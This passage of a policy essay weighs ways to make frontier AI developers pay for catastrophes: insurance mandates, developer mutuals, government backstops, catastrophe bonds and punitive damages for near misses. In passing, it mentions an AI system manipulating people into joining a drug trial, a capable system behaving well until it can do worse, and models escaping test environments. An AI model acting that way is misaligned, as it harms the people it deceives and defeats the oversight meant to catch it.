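| Michigan fuel tanks, 1995 | Yes | Large oil companies could | Private insurers replaced the state fund | Yes. Leaks fell by more than 20% |
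| Tankers carrying Iranian oil, 2012 | Yes, at most ports | Rarely | Yes, governments and state insurers | Some trade stopped, with no sign of more care |
| Small-town police | Rarely by law | Large cities do | Sometimes | Some departments closed and others changed tactics |
| Cyber insurance after 2019 | Often by contract | Yes | Other insurers, at higher prices | More security measures, with an uncertain effect on attacks |
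| Swine flu vaccine makers, 1976 | No | They refused to | Yes, the federal government | They withheld the vaccine until Congress acted |
| Frontier developer today | No | The richest can | Captives are possible | Probably little |

The changes in Texas and Michigan are the best documented. In both states, firms needed cover to stay in business, and the seller could observe much of the risk it was pricing. A frontier developer doesn't need cover to release a model, and an insurer would find a model much harder to assess than a steel tank. A small AI company whose customers demand proof of insurance is more like a small town's police department, because it would have to take seriously an insurer's threat to withdraw cover.

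The richest developers are more like the largest Texas producers, which carried on as before when the bond rule took effect. Those producers could generally afford to plug their own wells, so the public lost little when they stayed in business. Anthropic could also pay for a $10 billion accident. It could not pay for a $1 trillion disaster, much as the smallest Texas producers could not pay to plug their wells, but no bonding company could stop it from operating by refusing it a bond.

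## Compulsory cover, mutual insurers and government backstops for AI

Texas could stop an oil producer from operating without a bond because the law made bonds compulsory. No American law on frontier AI appears to require developers to buy insurance or prove that they could pay for an accident. Several proposals would change this by making developers buy cover, insure one another or share the largest losses with the government.

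### What current law requires

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report their models' risks and safeguards. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, the law caps fines at $1 million, even when an incident kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Governor Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that relied more on liability. Victims can still sue under ordinary law, but SB 53 doesn't ensure that the developer could pay them.

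CSIS reports that Illinois passed a law in July 2026 requiring frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to get outside audits. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires incident reports. Audits may improve safety, but an auditor, unlike an insurer, does not promise to pay victims if the model causes harm.

The main bipartisan proposal in Congress, the Great American AI Act, also relies on outside checks. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft in June 2026. It would make developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue hire a licensed verification body, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. CSIS's detailed description of the draft mentions no insurance requirement.

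Europe came closer to compulsory cover in October 2020, when the European Parliament asked for a law requiring operators of high-risk AI systems to carry liability insurance. The European Commission left this requirement out of the AI Liability Directive it proposed in 2022, and the directive never became law (Tran, 2026, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*).

### What developers have said about liability

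In 2024, Anthropic told California lawmakers that it preferred "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes" to enforcement before any harm had occurred. Under its proposal, a developer would share liability if its safety plan fell short of best practices and that shortfall materially contributed to the disaster. Weil objected that following best practices may not be enough, because nobody yet knows how to make the most advanced systems safe.

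Anthropic's position on lawsuits had not changed much by late 2026. In October, a federal bill it had drafted for congressional offices leaked. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, replied that the draft "preserves the role of state common law on liability" and that the bill's risk threshold, taken from California law, would not absolve companies of liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the statement and criticizes other parts of the bill, including how hard it would be for the government to block a dangerous model. State common law would still let victims sue, but they would have to prove negligence, and the developer might not have enough money left to pay them.

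The following month, Anthropic's chief executive published an outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It lists five principles, none of which is compulsory insurance: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier.

No frontier developer appears to have publicly asked for an insurance mandate. However, Rosanes reported that researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI helped write *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which lists a developers' mutual as one possible way to cover catastrophes. Their involvement doesn't commit either company to the idea.

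### A mandate for catastrophes only

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends requiring frontier developers to carry liability insurance for the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Trout calls this a "narrow, deep and restrictive" mandate. It would exclude routine claims, and a developer could not meet it with a captive insurer that covered only that developer.

Car insurance mandates are broader but require less cover. Nearly every American state has one, and many accept a limit as low as $25,000 per injured person. A similar rule for AI might make every developer buy $25 million of cover for everyday errors. Insurers already sell policies of that size, and customers already punish developers for such errors, so the rule would do little about catastrophes.

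Banning captives is harder to justify. A captive holding $10 billion could compensate victims, and the developer's own money would be at risk, but no outsider would have a financial reason to inspect the model. The ban makes sense if the mandate is mainly meant to secure that inspection, but if it is meant to secure compensation, the ban removes the one kind of cover that a rich developer can certainly arrange.

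Trout also finds that insurance works best alongside liability rules that do not depend on fault, or that make one company responsible for the whole accident. Insurers would then spend less time arguing about whose policy should pay. But a bank would have less reason to use an AI model carefully if it knew the model's developer would bear all the liability.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has also called for compulsory liability insurance. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* supports the idea by comparing AI with cars. American car insurers fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians, and the insurers want accurate ratings because they pay for crashes.

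Car insurers can check a safety rating against large numbers of claims, though. An insurer that thought a developer had a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of disaster, when the true chance was 1 in 1,000, would probably collect premiums for decades without discovering its mistake. Its lower premiums would also undercut more careful insurers. This is a good reason to prefer a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, as Trout does. But a single insurer could keep a developer out of the market altogether by refusing to cover it.

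### What happens if nobody will sell the cover

Suppose a law requires every frontier developer to carry $10 billion of catastrophe cover, but insurers will sell only $500 million. The regulator would have to either enforce the law, which would ban frontier AI, or exempt everyone until more cover becomes available, which would leave the law with no effect. Such a shortfall is a real danger. Anthropic has told investors that there may be no single insurer with enough capacity to cover a catastrophe, as Zeballos-Roig reported.

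Insurers' refusal would be a poor way to decide on a ban, even though some people would welcome one. Refusal would partly reflect how much capital insurers had and how few developers there were to share the risk, so insurers could refuse a careful developer along with a reckless one.

Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring only as much insurance as the market offers on reasonable terms, as the Price-Anderson Act does for reactors. They could also accept cash held in trust for victims. But if the required amount were $10 billion, Anthropic could afford to set it aside and a start-up with $2 billion could not, so the rule would protect the largest developers from competition.

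Weil suggests basing insurance requirements on the most harm a particular system would be likely to cause. This would spare companies with weaker models, though he says it would probably need better methods for evaluating AI. It would still effectively ban any model that could plausibly do $1 trillion of harm, since nobody could insure it.

### How a developers' mutual would work

Developers could pool their own money in a mutual instead of waiting for insurers. Each member would pay a premium and might have to pay more after a large claim. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, argues that a mutual would also enforce safety standards, review members' accidents and fund shared research. According to the article, most lawsuits end in settlements between lawyers, without experts finding out what went wrong. Dattani and co-authors Trout and Rune Kvist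 all work for the AI insurer AIUC.

Shipowners' protection and indemnity clubs are the usual model for mutual insurance of AI risk. Twelve clubs insure about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. In recent years, each club has paid the first $10 million of a claim itself and shared the rest, up to $100 million, with the other clubs. They have jointly bought reinsurance for claims above that. A shipowner whose vessel causes an oil spill can therefore draw on contributions from the owners of thousands of other ships.

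Four or five AI developers can't spread a loss nearly as thinly. If five equal members shared a $25 billion claim, each would owe $5 billion. A disaster caused by one developer could also drive customers and investors away from the others just when they owed this money.

Some proposals would enlarge the pool by including AI vendors and the businesses that use AI in finance, health care or hiring. That would bring in thousands of members, but many would depend on the same few models. If one of those models failed, many members would make claims at the same time.

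The stronger argument for a mutual is that it gives rivals a reason to watch one another. A related proposal, shared residual liability, would make frontier developers collectively responsible for whatever a bankrupt developer could not pay (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). This might lead them to form a mutual, as many large American law firms have done despite competing for clients.

Suppose five developers each have $100 billion and a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing $300 billion of harm. A precaution that costs one developer $120 million a year would halve its chance of causing that harm.

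| Who gains from the precaution | Yearly saving under ordinary liability | Yearly saving under shared residual liability |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that takes it | $50 million | $50 million |
| The other four developers together | $0 | $100 million |
| Victims and taxpayers | $100 million | $0 |
| Total | $150 million | $150 million |

The developer would reject the precaution under ordinary liability. Under shared residual liability, the precaution saves the five developers more in total than it costs, so the other four have reason to help pay for it or insist on it. But each of the four saves only $25 million and might leave that to the others. A mutual insurer could solve this problem by charging all its members for inspections and charging the riskiest ones higher premiums.

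Under this scheme, the developer that causes the disaster still loses everything it has. In a mutual that split claims equally, it would pay only a fifth of each claim and have less reason to take care. Both arrangements would also require competitors to examine one another's unreleased models, which raises problems with trade secrets and antitrust law. Developers in other countries might not join.

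### Adding a government layer

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* also lists government backstops among the options for catastrophes. According to CSIS, it sketches a system with roughly $500 million of private cover, then an industry-funded pool in the low tens of billions, then a government backstop. The table applies these layers to three losses, assuming a $25 billion pool with five equal members and no limit on the government's payment.

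| Total loss | Private cover pays | Industry pool pays | Each developer's share of the pool payment | Government pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $300 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $10 billion | $500 million | $9.5 billion | $1.9 billion | $0 |
| $100 billion | $500 million | $25 billion | $5 billion | $74.5 billion |

The largest loss matches the report's $100 billion catastrophe scenario. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*, the wider economic damage could reach trillions of dollars if insurers then withdrew cover, businesses stopped adopting AI and investors left the industry. A backstop might keep insurers in the market, though it would not pay for most of that damage.

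The effect on developers depends on whether the government pays before or after the responsible company runs out of money. Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets could halve a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of the $100 billion disaster. With full liability, that precaution would be worth $50 million a year to the developer. If the system capped the developer's payment at $5.5 billion (its share of the pool plus the private layer), the precaution would be worth less than $3 million a year, leaving little financial reason to take it. If the developer had to use up its own assets before the government paid, it would keep the full incentive, and government money would mainly protect victims.

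CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop in stages, with the government paying only for losses beyond those the industry covers. State regulators would first identify which AI losses insurers exclude and require each insurer to state whether its policies cover AI. Congress could then decide whether a backstop was needed and how large to make it. This order is sensible because nobody knows yet how much of the risk private insurers would take.

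A government guarantee is valuable even in years without a disaster, so CSIS is too generous when it says that a backstop would cost nothing if AI proved insurable because it would never pay out. If the $100 billion loss has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the government's expected payment is about $75 million a year. A private reinsurer that had to hold the full $74.5 billion would need to charge about $6 billion a year at an 8% cost of capital. The government can provide the cover more cheaply because it can borrow after the event, which is the best economic argument for a backstop. But if the government charges developers nothing, it is still subsidizing them, and they may build riskier systems.

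CSIS reports that *Underwriting the Agent Economy* similarly criticises the federal terrorism programme for working as a subsidy and creating moral hazard. Tran objects more broadly to spending public money on private technological risk where the public benefit is less clear than it is for vaccines. A fair premium would answer part of this objection, though governments would struggle to calculate one.

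China openly uses state support for insurance as industrial policy. Guidelines issued in March 2026 call for a national risk-reserve system to support insurance in priority technologies, according to CSIS, and the state-controlled insurer PICC already covers some claims over AI-generated content. The stated aim is to speed up adoption. If the US created a backstop to compete with China, it could easily give less priority to making developers careful.

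*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes another three-layer system, with compulsory private liability insurance, an industry pool and federal reinsurance. The pool would absorb recurring losses that fall short of a catastrophe. This seems the wrong use for it, because private insurers can already price many such losses and a shared pool would make careful developers pay for their rivals' routine mistakes.

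### Deciding when a backstop pays

A backstop needs a rule for deciding which disasters qualify. CSIS proposes that Congress define the kind of model failure, the minimum total loss and the official who certifies the event. It warns that without clear definitions, lawsuits over which events qualify could take up the system's first decade. One company, Merck, spent more than five years in a dispute over how a few words in a war exclusion applied to its claim.

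Even CSIS's definition would leave difficult cases. If criminals use a model to shut down hospitals and the model does what they ask, it is unclear whether the model has failed. If a hospital's staff also ignored a warning, insurers could argue that people caused the loss. Responsibility is easier to assign under nuclear law because investigators can trace radiation to a particular plant.

Leaving the decision to an official would be faster but more political. The Treasury secretary has never certified an attack under the terrorism programme, so insurers have little idea how the secretary would treat a borderline case. Congress could instead tie payments to court judgments and settlements against a developer. The government would pay once these passed a set amount and the developer could not pay the rest. Victims would still have to prove their claims, which could take years, but nobody would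 need a separate definition of an AI catastrophe.

### Catastrophe bonds

Developers might also be able to pass some of the risk to investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers and reinsurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate company, which holds it in safe assets and pays them a high return. If a disaster defined in the contract happens, the money goes to the company that sponsored the bond. Otherwise, investors get it back at the end of the term.

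Suppose a developer sponsors a three-year, $500 million bond and pays investors $50 million a year on top of the interest from the safe assets. If no qualifying disaster occurs, the developer will have paid $150 million by the end. If one does, it receives $500 million towards its victims' claims. The money is already set aside, so the payout doesn't depend on an insurer staying solvent.

AI Frontiers identifies hedge funds and other large institutions as the natural buyers, and argues that the bonds could push developers towards tougher safety standards. This could work if investors charged careless developers more. But a typical bond lasts about three years, and its price usually stays fixed while the developer releases several new models. If those models were more dangerous, the developer would pay more only when it next needed a bond. Developers also have little reason to sponsor a bond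 voluntarily to cover harm that a court might never make them pay for.

Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes rarely hurt the rest of their portfolios. An AI disaster could bring down technology shares at the same time, so investors would want a higher return on AI bonds. The size of the market is another limit. Catastrophe bonds outstanding worldwide totaled somewhat more than $50 billion in 2025, after almost three decades of growth. A $25 billion AI pool funded this way would be about half the size of that market.

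The trigger would be a problem here too. In 2017 the World Bank sold bonds to fund emergency help in a pandemic, but they paid out only if an outbreak had lasted at least 12 weeks and met criteria for deaths and growth. They paid about $196 million for Covid-19, but only after the disease had spread across the world. An AI bond would need a trigger that was quick, easy to verify and hard for the developer to influence, and there is no obvious candidate.

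### Penalties for near misses

Under Weil's proposal, courts would impose punitive damages for near misses, so a developer would pay before a catastrophe. In his example, an AI system struggles to recruit people honestly for a drug trial, so it manipulates them into taking part. Some suffer severe side effects and sue. The court would make the responsible company compensate them and also pay for the much larger disaster that a similar system might have caused.

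The size of the penalty depends on how often near misses happen. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and a near miss once every ten years. A $10 billion penalty for each near miss would cost it an average of $1 billion a year, the same as the expected harm from the disaster. If a $200 million annual precaution halved both risks, the developer would take it, because its penalties would fall by an average of $500 million a year. If there were only five near misses for every disaster, each penalty would have to be $200 billion, which a developer with $100 billion could not pay.

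This is the only proposal here that could make a developer with limited assets bear the full expected cost of a disaster it could never pay for. It has serious weaknesses besides the constitutional limits on punitive awards. A court would have to put a price on a disaster that had not happened, and experts could honestly disagree by a factor of a thousand. A developer could also avoid the awards by preventing near misses without making a disaster less likely. Weil recognizes a version of this problem in which a more capable AI system might behave well until it had a chance to do something much worse. If near misses turn out to be rare, he would consider requiring government approval before release.

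Insurers may play little part in this scheme. California and New York, among other states, generally don't let them pay punitive damages. A developer there would have to pay the penalty itself, which gives it more reason to take care but gives an insurer no reason to help prevent the near miss.

### Collecting information first

Because of cyber insurers' poor record, Schwarcz and Wolff prefer laws that make companies report incidents. They think Congress could have ordered wider reporting of cyberattacks twenty years before it did so in 2022. Regulators don't know which AI safeguards work best, but they can at least make companies disclose which ones they tried and what went wrong.

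Supporters of AI insurance want much of the same information. CSIS proposes compulsory reports of severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure, and a voluntary, anonymous database for other incidents. The database would copy an American aviation system that receives tens of thousands of reports a year, partly because it gives pilots some protection from punishment. That protection conflicts with Weil's plan, under which a developer might owe $10 billion for a near miss. The developer will not report it voluntarily unless the law stops victims from using the report in court.

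CSIS also recommends independent verification organizations, licensed bodies that would check AI systems against safety standards. The nonprofit Fathom developed the idea and sponsored the CSIS paper. Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, much as banks shopped for favorable credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that verifiers would need a public license and that state bills bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. These rules would help, but a verifier that wants to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. Letting an insurer or the regulator choose the verifier would address this more directly.

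Incident reports can show how often models help attackers or escape their test environments, but they are much less useful for estimating how many insurers would face claims at once. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* suggests adapting the Treasury's yearly terrorism exercise to AI. If insurers had to estimate their losses from a week-long failure of one widely used model, they would have a reason to find out which models their customers use.
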